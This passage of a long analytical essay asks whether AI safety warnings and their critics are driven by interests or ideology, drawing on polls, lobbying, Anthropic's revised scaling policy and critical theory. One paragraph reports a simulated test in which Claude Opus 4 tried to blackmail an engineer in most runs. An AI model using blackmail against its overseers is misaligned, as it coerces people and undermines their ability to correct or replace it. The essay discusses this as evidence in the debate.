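The first of these results is weaker than it looks. Silva instructed the language model to classify research on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of advanced systems. A paper about racist chatbots was therefore usually excluded from the safety category before its contents were counted. Silva acknowledges that this makes the result partly true by construction, and relies instead on where papers appeared and what words they used.

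Those measures withstand scrutiny better, and the most telling evidence comes from a few papers on safety's own tools. Researchers found that filters for toxic language, and some methods of training models to behave well, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. They presented this as an ethical problem, but it is also a safety failure, because the tools harm people they should protect. An engineer who reads only safety papers could easily miss these findings.

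Silva concludes that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on whose harm is at stake. But the figures could also arise because safety researchers write about models and seldom about people of any kind. Only 246 safety papers, or 11 percent, mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. If those 246 had named Black communities as often as the corresponding ethics papers did, about six would have done so. None did, but the sorting rule could account for a shortfall of six. To test the two explanations, researchers could drop the rule and compare how often safety papers discuss racial harm with how often they discuss present harms that fall mostly on prosperous people. If the papers discussed the second kind and ignored the first, Silva's explanation would be much better supported. If they ignored both, the field's focus on models would be enough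 to explain the figures.

AI companies could add discrimination to their safety frameworks without first agreeing on whether transhumanism descends from eugenics. Silva notes that most of these frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. The two exceptions are Cohere, whose framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, and Nvidia, whose framework requires an ethics committee to review cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale".

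## What of political interests, and the interests of those who doubt the risks?

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he blamed a conspiracy against AI and data centres and said only China was happy about it. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that he also accused Democrats of promoting the fear. Other critics suspect progressives, effective altruists or a technology elite. People who take the warnings seriously have accused the doubters of protecting an industry.

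### Who is supposed to gain from the warnings

The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* makes a conservative version of the accusation. It argues that progressives use "safety" as a cover for censorship, and its main evidence is that chatbots lecture users who raise subjects such as transgender identity. It also claims that people who want to halt AI altogether help the censors, because controlling what chatbots say looks moderate compared with a ban.

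This account at least includes a mechanism, which a simple experiment could test. If it is right, people who have just heard a call to ban advanced AI should become more willing to accept political filters on chatbots. Researchers could also test the chatbots themselves by asking for an essay in favour of voter ID laws and another against them, repeating this for many topics, and counting the refusals on each side. A large difference would show that the company had given its product a political slant, but it would not explain why anyone fears losing control of AI. The two issues are easy to confuse because companies use the word "safety" for both.

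Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing for Blaze Media, accuses Anthropic of wrapping its ambitions in the "bizarre, left-wing ideology" of effective altruism. His best lead is that Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows in major newsrooms. A critic who suspects selective publicity could compare the fellows' articles with their colleagues' on the same events to see whether the fellows quote worried researchers more often.

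Wilcox also calls Anthropic's warnings "sci-fi". Yet he argues that the company is hypocritical by citing a simulated test in which its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of runs. That result may embarrass Anthropic, but it is also some evidence that models can behave as the warnings describe.

On the left, Gebru and Torres argue in their TESCREAL thesis that talk of safety helps a wealthy elite concentrate power and evade accountability. Senator Bernie Sanders shares their distrust of that elite but believes the warnings about AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes his complaint that "a handful of the richest people in the world" have made virtually all the decisions about developing AI. He treats this as a reason to restrain the companies, so left-wing suspicion of billionaires can lead a person to fear AI as easily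 as to doubt the risks.

| Critic | Supposed beneficiary | How the warnings supposedly help |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | China and the Democrats | They slow American AI and turn people against data centres. |
| David Sacks | The largest AI companies | They justify rules that the companies write for themselves. |
| The Dossier | Progressives | They make control over chatbots look moderate. |
| Wilcox | Anthropic and its backers | They lead to rules that hold back Anthropic's competitors. |
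| Gebru and Torres | The people building AGI | They help these people to evade accountability. |

Some of these accusations contradict each other. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His ally Sacks suspected the same leaders of wanting regulation because it would protect them. One set of rules could hardly both bankrupt and protect the same companies. Wilcox complains that Anthropic lobbies to keep advanced chips out of China, then concludes that its policies would let China take the lead. He may be right that the policies would backfire, but then China's gain can't be the reason Anthropic supports them.

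Different groups can also use one belief for different ends. The economist Bruce Yandle's standard example is American laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked them because they sold more when the shops were shut. The bootleggers' profits might help explain why the laws lasted, but not why Baptists disapproved of drink. In the same way, an AI company, a senator and a rival government could all exploit a fear of AI that none of them created.

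Showing that somebody benefits from a belief is very weak evidence that the belief is ideological, because somebody gains from almost every politically important belief, including the well-founded ones. A political explanation of a belief becomes informative when it predicts who will hold the belief, who will reject it and when they will change their minds.

### Whether worry about AI belongs to one party

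Republicans were at first more worried about AI than Democrats, which is hard to explain if fear of AI is mainly a progressive cause. In the Pew Research Center's surveys of 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew (2025). Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a July 2023 poll, commissioned by a group that favours caution, in which three in four people in each party thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. By June 2025 the two parties were also about equal on general concern, at 51 and 50 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

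Polls from 2026 are more mixed. The figures below for May to July come from YouGov (2026), Narrative Strategies and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). Those for September and October come from a Politico poll described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and from an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Politico poll groups people by their 2024 vote, and the others by party.

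| Date in 2026 | Opinion | Democrats or left | Republicans or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| June | Losing control of powerful AI is a concern | 44% | 50% |
| June–July | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
| 13–15 September | AI development should pause | 58% | 44% |
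| 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| October | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

The parties differed over regulation before they differed much over danger. That fits an ordinary political disagreement about how much governments should do. The gap over danger looks wider from late September, but the pollsters asked different questions, so the table can't show exactly when the gap opened.

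A question that YouGov has repeated is more useful. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

The political diagnosis is therefore wrong about where public concern started, but it may be becoming more accurate. Trump's posts can't account for all of the change, because Fox News found in December 2025 that worry about AI among liberals had already risen 13 points in two years. Liberals may have been responding to news about AI or have come to associate the technology with a president they disliked. Conservatives may have seen nothing new to worry them, or they may have followed Trump in dismissing the danger.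 Pollsters could separate these effects by showing Trump's posts to a random half of respondents before asking about extinction. If the posts made Republicans less worried or Democrats more worried, politics would be influencing that group's doubt or fear.

Most of these questions also mix several worries. A truck driver interviewed for the AP-NORC poll mainly feared losing his job. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and only 33 percent worried more about AI acting on its own. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may never have considered the argument that machines could escape control.

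The public's opinions are also weak evidence about researchers' politics. Effective altruists' own surveys have found that most of them place themselves left of centre, which supports the descriptive part of Wilcox's claim. But many university scientists also lean left, as do Gebru, Torres and other fierce opponents of the movement. To connect left-wing politics with the fear of extinction, a critic would have to show that among researchers with similar training, those on the left are more afraid.

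### Who sponsors the bills and signs the statements

California's SB 1047 is weak evidence for the right-wing diagnosis. A Democratic state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote the bill, but other Democrats helped to defeat it. Representative Zoe Lofgren and several other Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom opposing it, and Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. In Washington, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill in September 2025 that would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal evaluation programme.

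Public statements have brought together stranger allies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Its signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. In September 2026 Bannon and Sanders were the main speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington where they and others demanded a stronger response to AI.

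These alliances are strong evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe serve only progressives, but weaker evidence that politics plays no part. Bannon might welcome the fear because it turns his followers against Silicon Valley's liberals, and Sanders because it turns his against billionaires. A critic could test this by looking at how each man responds when the danger comes from someone other than his political opponents. If Bannon lost interest once a company he liked was building the most dangerous model, it would seem more likely that he had raised the risk to attack his opponents than because he believed in it.

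### Doubt as a way to delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) offers the best-developed diagnosis of the doubters, comparing them with the tobacco industry. It examines the argument that governments should hold off on major AI rules until there is strong evidence of harm. Lofgren and Newsom used this argument against SB 1047. So did Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted governments to first establish what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

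Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased research, publicised the remaining uncertainty and asked everyone to wait for more evidence. To show the likeness to the debate about AI, they print three anonymous quotations and invite readers to guess the subject of each. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking, a 1990 paper against action on climate change and the letter by Lofgren and her colleagues.

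The quotations do sound alike, but anyone who doubts a danger would ask for evidence, including someone who is right to doubt it. The difference between their public and private statements exposed the tobacco companies. In a 1969 memo, an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped to run its campaign and later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues offer nothing comparable from an AI company, so the parallel is a reason to look for such documents but can't replace them.

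The comparison is also imperfect because researchers had studied large numbers of smokers with cancer by 1965, whereas there are no past extinctions caused by AI to study. Sceptics can fairly say that the evidence for AI catastrophe is less direct. But for the same reason, waiting for direct evidence would be a poor policy if the danger were real. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

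Their strongest evidence about interests concerns *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by 17 researchers that called for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to major rules. Five of the 17 did not disclose their ties to companies. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of the AI companies World Labs and Together.ai. In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name the companies.

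The five should have disclosed their ties, since a legislator who knew of them might well have read the article differently. But not disclosing them doesn't show that the ties influenced what the five wrote. The other 12 authors made the same argument, and Casper and colleagues report no such ties for them. Casper and colleagues also warn readers against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as one group.

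Casper and colleagues offer a basis for a better test. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring every packet to list its ingredients is process regulation. They accept that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require registration, outside testing and incident reports as soon as possible, because these produce the missing evidence. Someone who sincerely wants more evidence should therefore support such rules, while someone who wants delay should find reasons to oppose them too.

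Some of those under suspicion do fairly well on this test. The 17 researchers asked for a registry, testing and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues object that the researchers gave regulators no particular role. Fei-Fei Li, one of the five with undisclosed ties, later helped lead an expert group that advised California on AI policy. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so his veto of SB 1047 looks less like a tactic to avoid all regulation. A company that called the danger unproven and also lobbied against having to report accidents would do badly on the test.

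The test can mislead because a sincere sceptic might oppose a process rule that is badly written or expensive. Casper and colleagues also study AI risks for a living, and laws that require risk assessments would create work for people like them, though readers can check their argument.

### What the doubters stand to lose

Some prominent doubters have a lot of money at stake. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump in September that alarm about AI was excessive, runs Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips that AI companies buy. On the morning of Trump's posts, share prices slipped because investors thought a slower build-out of AI might reduce demand for chips. Casado's firm invests in AI start-ups. When either man says the danger is exaggerated, he is like the inspector who works for the dams' owner and passes a dam as sound, so his reassurance deserves little weight.

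Yann LeCun is harder to assess. He worked at Meta for about 12 years, then left and founded his own AI company. He remained sceptical about extinction risk after leaving, but he still had a stake in AI, so his move doesn't show what he would think without one.

Many other doubters have no such stake. The superforecasters in the 2023 collaboration were paid to take part whatever they concluded. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers who wrote a book criticising exaggerated claims about AI, reject estimates of the probability of catastrophe because there are no past cases to check them against. Alexander pointed out that many academics with nothing to sell fear extinction. By the same reasoning, industry money can't be the main reason people doubt the risk. Sceptics may have other interests, such as book sales or a reputation for independence, but so may people who warn of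 the risk.

Political spending shows more clearly what people with money want from the dispute. In August 2025 a network of political action committees called Leading the Future announced commitments of more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws, especially state ones. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and is led by two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican.

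Both groups support candidates from both parties, so they are divided more by their attitude to regulation than by left and right. Brockman has described his political donations as personal, but they make it harder to believe that OpenAI's leaders all want the government to restrain them. Anthropic's donation is consistent with both sincere concern and a wish to shape the rules. None of these donations helps anyone estimate the danger. A legislator who changes her vote after receiving such money may be doing her donor a favour, but if she had already held the same view for years, the donor may have chosen her because they agreed.

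### Mannheim's problem

Nearly everyone in this dispute has some interest at stake, so each side can keep explaining the other's views by its interests. In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), the sociologist Karl Mannheim observed that Marxists explained their opponents' ideas by social position but exempted their own. Once other groups learned the method, they could use it against Marxists too, and Mannheim thought a consistent thinker had to apply it to himself.

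But if social position shapes all thought about society, it also shapes the critic's own. If tracing a belief to the believer's position is enough to discredit it, then her theory can be discredited in the same way. If a belief can survive such an explanation, she has not yet discredited the one she set out to expose.

Mannheim hoped that intellectuals could partly escape the influence of social position on their thinking. He argued that they came from many classes and that their education acquainted them with rival outlooks, which they might combine into a fuller view. This doesn't help much in the dispute over AI, because intellectuals have interests of their own in it. A professor who criticises AI safety research may be competing with it for students, grants and attention, and one who defends it may hope for a fellowship from one of its donors. Education can make people aware of such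 pressures but also better at explaining them away.

### Bloor's symmetry principle

The sociologist David Bloor went further than Mannheim, who had largely exempted mathematics and natural science from social explanation. Bloor's symmetry principle, set out in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), is that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. He objected to historians who explained successful theories by the evidence and failed ones by prejudice, as though only mistakes had social causes. He also required sociologists to apply their explanations to sociology itself.

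A woman might believe that astronauts landed on the moon because she trusts her teachers and the newspapers, while a man believes that the government faked the landing because he trusts his brother and a website. Hardly anyone can check this personally, so trust in other people explains both beliefs. It would be a mistake to explain only his belief that way and attribute hers entirely to the facts, though her sources may be far more reliable.

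Critics of Bloor, including the philosopher Larry Laudan, objected that beliefs reached by good reasoning may need a different kind of explanation from those reached by wishful thinking. For example, someone who has worked through a proof believes the theorem because of the proof. Bloor could answer that she had to learn from other people what counts as a proof. This dispute matters little for judging critiques of AI safety. Symmetry works well as a rule for starting an investigation because it keeps the investigator from assuming which side has responded to the evidence. She can still conclude that one side responded to it better.

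Several critiques of AI safety would look weaker under this rule. Seymour explains the warnings by their usefulness to AI companies, but explains his own scepticism by what language models are really like. Someone could just as easily say that he writes for socialist readers who would hate to hear that an AI executive was right, and that explanation would be no better supported than his. Häggström, on the other side of the debate, breaks the same rule when he offers a psychological diagnosis of AI ethicists but treats the fear of extinction as simply reasonable.

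### What a critic can do about it

A critic can accept symmetry and stop treating a social cause as enough to discredit a belief. She then has to ask whether the cause makes people more accurate, as the flood insurer's profits do, or less accurate, as the inspector's contract with the dams' owner does. In the dispute over AI, she might find that owning shares makes employees complacent and that a fellowship makes students alarmist, or that neither has much effect. This avoids Mannheim's problem, because her own social position would discredit her conclusions only if it made her less accurate.

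The critic can also claim only that one funder's preferences have skewed the research on one question. This does not imply that her own beliefs are skewed, so it avoids Mannheim's problem, which arises from the claim that social position shapes all thought about society. Bianchin's three conditions restrict the accusation in this way, since they require a particular distortion with a particular source. But a critic who makes this narrower claim can no longer dismiss a whole field with one explanation.

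The critic should let other people test her critique the same way she would test its target, whichever answer she prefers. She should also say in advance what would count against it, as Silva did. Others could ask whether critics of AI safety receive more money or airtime when their criticism suits a powerful group, and whether these critics notice bad arguments for their own side as readily as bad arguments against it.

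A simple version of this test changes only the names. Researchers could tell one group of critics that a newsroom accepted a $500,000 grant from a donor who fears AI, tell another group that the same grant came from a company that sells chips, and ask both how much the grant would bias the newsroom's reporting. They could do the same with campaign donations. Someone who thinks that Anthropic's money makes candidates fear AI, but that Andreessen Horowitz only supports candidates who already agree with it, should be able to show that the two groups of candidates behaved differently before they received the money.

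## What does critical theory offer for judging such a diagnosis?

A critic who has shown that AI companies helped to spread a belief about AI still has to say what is wrong with the belief, and by whose standard. If she tells safety researchers that they should care more about discrimination than extinction, they can reply that they rank the two differently. If she adopts their ranking, she may have accepted what she wanted to question. Philosophers in critical theory, a tradition that studies society to help people free themselves from domination, have worked on this problem for decades. They disagree about whether the critic should start from the norms people already profess, from the experience of those who suffer, or from how power spreads beliefs.

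### Holding a practice to its own norms

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi defends immanent critique, which criticises a practice by the standards it professes. Fraser (2023), in *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, explains her method with the example of meritocracy. An ordinary critic of hypocrisy says that talent should decide who rises, that birth matters more in practice, and that society should try harder. Jaeggi's immanent critic says that trying harder won't work, because a meritocracy lets talented people keep unequal rewards, which they pass on to their children until birth decides again. Since following the ideal produces the violations, people need a different ideal. The critic develops it by working out why the old one failed.

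The critic therefore has to show that people really hold the norm, that they violate it, and that the violations come from the norm itself and not from carelessness. In *Qu'est-ce que la critique de l'idéologie ?*, Jaeggi (2008) argues that the philosopher Theodor Adorno's remark that ideologies are "both true and false" is no longer a paradox when critics work this way. The meritocratic ideal, for example, can contain something worth keeping even though a society organised around it can't honour it.

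Calibration is one of several norms professed by AI safety researchers that a critic could examine this way. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about a fifth of the events to which she gives a 20 percent chance actually happen. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction that way, but people who admire calibration may still expect a number for everything. Researchers may then supply numbers that nobody will ever grade, and listeners may trust them as if they came from forecasts that had been graded and done well. If so, the norm undermines itself. Researchers could test this by showing readers the same extinction estimate with and without the forecaster's good record on elections. If the record made readers much more confident in the estimate, they would be trusting a skill that the forecaster had never shown on such questions.

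Disclosing conflicts of interest would reveal reviewers' financial ties but would not supply independent reviewers. When Anthropic (2026) announced its new safety policy, it promised outside reviewers who know AI safety research deeply and have no major conflicts of interest. But the field has few donors, and some of them invested in Anthropic, so the people who know the research best are also likely to have taken money from someone with a stake in the company. To show that the problem is systematic, a critic would have to count the qualified reviewers and find out who has paid them.

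### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented case is the norm of binding commitments. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk that required stricter safeguards as its models gained dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the promise covered deploying models as well as developing them.

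On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with a version that contains no such unilateral promise. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic does make some commitments that apply when it is confident that other developers are doing the same. It also publishes safety goals, which it will grade but does not regard as hard commitments, and promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

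The company attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It concedes that this has not yet happened.

Anthropic gives further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer call the risk low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Meanwhile, American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND had reported that protection against the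 most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have kept the old policy by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the new flexibility as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to break free when he heard the Sirens. A promise to pause is useful for the same reason, since it is supposed to hold when rivals are close and the company would rather continue.

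A critic of hypocrisy would say that Anthropic should have kept its promise to pause, while an immanent critic would say that such a promise tends to defeat itself. Anthropic wanted to stay among the leading companies so that it could influence how the industry handled danger, but it also wanted to stop when the danger grew too great. A company that stops alone may lose the position that it says makes its caution useful. The pressure to drop the promise therefore grows just as the promise begins to matter. The remedy is for someone outside the company to enforce the pause on all companies at once. Anthropic says that outside bodies governing every leading developer would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations.

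This is a good argument, but one company's change of policy is weak evidence that the failure is systematic. If the argument is right, other companies should loosen their voluntary rules as competition increases, while legal rules that bind them all should last longer. The old promise also had some effect. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build stronger filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. On the other hand, Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, so it could have foreseen the problem. It says it had hoped that governments would be ready to act by the time the hardest safeguards were required. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the new policy three more times, which illustrates how easily a company can change its own rules.

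Fraser asks a more basic question, which is why a self-defeating norm is a fault at all. She imagines three experts advising a government on global warming. Two think that carbon emissions exceed a certain level, and two think that emissions above that level would raise temperatures by at least 1.5 degrees over the next three decades. But only one thinks that temperatures will rise that much. Each expert is consistent, yet by majority vote the panel contradicts itself, which is a serious fault in a body that has to give advice. If three strangers gave the same answers to an opinion poll, the majority views would conflict in the same way, but nobody would have done anything wrong. Fraser thinks that demands for coherence apply only to agents, and that whole societies are more like the poll than the panel. A critic who replies that contradictions make a society unstable is relying on the principle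 that societies should be stable, and has to defend it like any other moral principle.

The objection barely weakens a critique of Anthropic, since Fraser counts corporations among the things that resemble agents. A company makes plans and promises, and a critic can fairly ask whether they are consistent. AI safety research as a whole is more like the poll. If some researchers prize calibration while others make the careless forecasts, the field has violated no norm of its own, so a critic needs to name the people or organisations that hold the norm. Jaeggi also has a partial reply, because she treats practices as attempts to solve problems and judges them by whether they succeed. Nearly everyone in AI safety wants to prevent disasters, so a critic who shows that their methods make disasters harder to prevent criticises them on grounds they already accept.

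### When a group sees its situation differently

Haslanger (2020), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, looks for the critic's standpoint among the people whom a practice harms. She uses the term "consciousness raising" for the process in which these people compare experiences and come to see their situation in a new way. In one of her examples, girls at a Maryland high school learned in 2019 that boys had ranked them by looks. The school gave one boy detention. Forty girls then went to the main office to protest, and at a meeting several described other harassment inside and outside the school. The incident had looked like one boy's bad behaviour, but it became a complaint about how boys at the school treated girls.

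A feeling that something is wrong doesn't yet justify such a complaint, just as a child's dislike of bedtime is no reason for her parents to change it. Haslanger describes what else the group has to do, though not always in this order:

- Members compare experiences to find out whether the trouble comes from themselves, from one badly behaved person or from their social position. They need to guard against bias, including the bias of the group's more powerful members.
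- They look for words that fit what they have noticed. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists who began meeting in 1974, used "smart-ugly" for the way others had treated them as clever girls.
- They propose an explanation of the harm, test it against evidence from outside the group, and revise it.
- They then claim that the practice is unjust.

The result is a pro tanto claim, which others must take into account but stronger considerations may outweigh. It can be warranted even if its targets never accept it.

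Workers who sort violent images to train an AI company's filters might each think their nightmares are a personal weakness. If they then talked, learned that workers at other firms have nightmares too, and discovered that strict quotas leave no time for breaks, they would have good grounds to complain about the quotas. But they couldn't learn from their own experience why newspapers write about extinction and ignore them. To blame AI safety researchers for that, they would need evidence about newsrooms.

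Haslanger recognises that people with false assumptions can go through the same process. Parents who think vaccines injured their children also meet, compare stories, find a pattern and feel that they finally understand, and so do neo-Nazis. She answers that the group must test its explanation, and that nobody has to honour a demand based on claims the evidence refutes. She admits that this won't convince such groups and that evidence can't settle every moral claim. She also says her argument remains seriously incomplete until she can say more about what makes an inquiry objective.

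Her answer is sensible, but it means that much of the justification for a new outlook comes from testing it. The outlook may help people notice facts, but the strength of their conviction is not evidence that it is correct. This applies to AI safety researchers as well as their critics. Ahmed and colleagues imagined a student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and changes her career. She has gone through something very like consciousness raising. Her new outlook deserves trust to the extent that she and her friends expose it to people who might refute it. They also can't compare experiences of the problem, one of Haslanger's usual sources of evidence, because nobody has lived through an extinction.

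Critics who want to test their explanations often turn to critical AI studies, the branch of the humanities and social sciences that examines AI's place in society. In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (2024), Fabian Offert and Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal argue that their colleagues in the field expect single examples to explain too much, rely on theories developed for earlier ideas of computing, and focus too heavily on a cause-and-effect model of algorithmic harm. They want the field to make better use of the humanities' skill in analysing cultural objects closely.

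Critics of AI safety make similar mistakes. One chatbot lecture about gender isn't enough to establish a company's politics, just as one transcript of attempted blackmail isn't enough to establish how a model usually behaves. Critics can also oversimplify causes. If someone loses her benefits after a program flags her file, the cause may be the program, the official who never checked the file, or the budget cut that left one official with a thousand files. A critic who blames only the program may propose the wrong remedy.

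### Beliefs that power produces about itself

Aytac and Rossi (2023), in *Ideology Critique without Morality*, think Haslanger trusts social movements too much. For example, an anti-racist movement controlled by its better-off members may overlook class. They also distrust moral convictions in general, because powerful people have had so much influence on those convictions. In their alternative, radical realism, the critic looks for a flaw in how people came to hold a belief, without first deciding that anything is unjust.

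In their simplest example, people in a patriarchal society believe that father has everyone's best interests at heart, because fathers taught them to believe it. Aytac and Rossi compare this to a scholar who reviews her own article for a journal. She may be its best critic, but an editor would be reckless to rely on her report. Most people tend to believe what suits their group. Powerful people can also spread such beliefs and protect them from challenge. Aytac and Rossi therefore reject a belief as a product of self-justifying power if it meets two conditions:

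- Hierarchical power explains why the belief is widespread.
- The belief's persistence helps to preserve the social order that depends on this power.

A good mathematics teacher passes this test despite her authority over her pupils, because they can learn to follow the proof themselves. Failing the test does not make a belief false. One man may support absolute monarchy because his parents drilled it into him, and another because he found the argument in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* convincing. The test counts only against the way the first man acquired his belief, which is how Aytac and Rossi avoid the genetic fallacy.

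In *Against Realist Ideology Critique*, the political theorist Matt Sleat (2025) makes three objections to the test. First, an interest doesn't always distort a belief, so it justifies suspicion but doesn't show that the belief lacks warrant. Second, any argument for a hierarchy benefits whoever is at the top, so if benefit were enough to discredit an argument, every such argument would fail. Third, he thinks people invoke motivated reasoning to explain an error they have already found. When a father refuses to believe that his son takes drugs, others call it self-deception because the evidence of drugs is overwhelming. If Sleat is right, a critic has to show what the powerful got wrong, which radical realists had hoped to avoid.

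Rossi (2025), in *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?*, answers with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified only if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. This is a good reply to Sleat's last point, since the woman with the stuck thermometer lost her reason for her belief even though nobody had shown it to be false. But she knew that the needle was stuck. If she had known only that the thermometer was old, she should have checked it before ignoring it. So Rossi still needs evidence that power has made people's reasoning unreliable in the case at hand. He is content with a general argument against hierarchies and considers Sleat's discomfort political.

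Rossi also considers Rebecca Clark's objection that people may have other, better reasons for a belief that power has helped to spread. He replies that in the cases he studies, such as ordinary beliefs about private property, these reasons do little to explain why the belief is common. That reply is weaker for AI safety, where many researchers can point to published arguments and experiments.

Warnings of extinction fit the pattern badly. Fathers who wanted to keep their authority would be unlikely to teach their families that fathers are dangerous and should be restrained. Norbert Wiener and many academics also worried about AI without being influenced by AI companies, so corporate power doesn't explain the worry well.

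The belief that the danger is a reason for careful companies to keep building fits much better. It resembles a father's warning that the streets are unsafe and that only he can protect the family. Anthropic reasons similarly when it says that a pause by responsible developers could leave the world less safe. It may be right, but it is judging its own case. Under its new policy, it also decides whether its models' benefits justify their risks, and requires outside review of that reasoning only in certain circumstances.

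The belief in careful builders helps Anthropic raise money and hire staff. Whether it meets the other condition depends on whose opinions one examines. Most Americans want AI to slow down or stop, so the companies have evidently not persuaded the public. Inside the companies, hiring and fear of dismissal could explain why the belief is common. A critic could check this by questioning staff before they join and after they leave.

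Aytac and Rossi distrust people who set the standards by which others will judge them, so calls for restraint also need scrutiny. A company that asks for oversight but wants to write the rules and choose the auditors is still partly judging itself, whereas one that asks for a regulator with the power to shut it down is giving up control. The same test applies to those who doubt the danger. When the head of a chip company says the danger is exaggerated, his position helps him spread a belief that protects his business.

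### Could competition explain it?

In *What's New in the New Ideology Critique?* (2020), Kirun Sankaran objects that critics such as Haslanger and Jaeggi pay too little attention to strategy. By his account, they share the view that a widespread distortion in how people understand the world keeps bad arrangements going. But people can see an arrangement's faults clearly and still keep to it, because nobody gains by changing alone. When Swedes drove on the left, a driver convinced that the right was better would have been foolish to switch by himself, and explaining the advantages to him again would not have helped. Sweden changed sides in September 1967 by setting one day for everyone to switch.

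An invented example shows how competition could drive two AI companies in the same way. If both pause, each earns 40. If both continue, each earns 50. If only one continues, it earns 90 and the other earns nothing. A catastrophe would cost each company 500, and its probability is 2 percent if both pause, 8 percent if one continues and 10 percent if both do. Subtracting the expected cost of a catastrophe from the earnings gives what each choice is worth to a company:

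| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 30 | −40 |
| **Company continues** | 50 | 0 |

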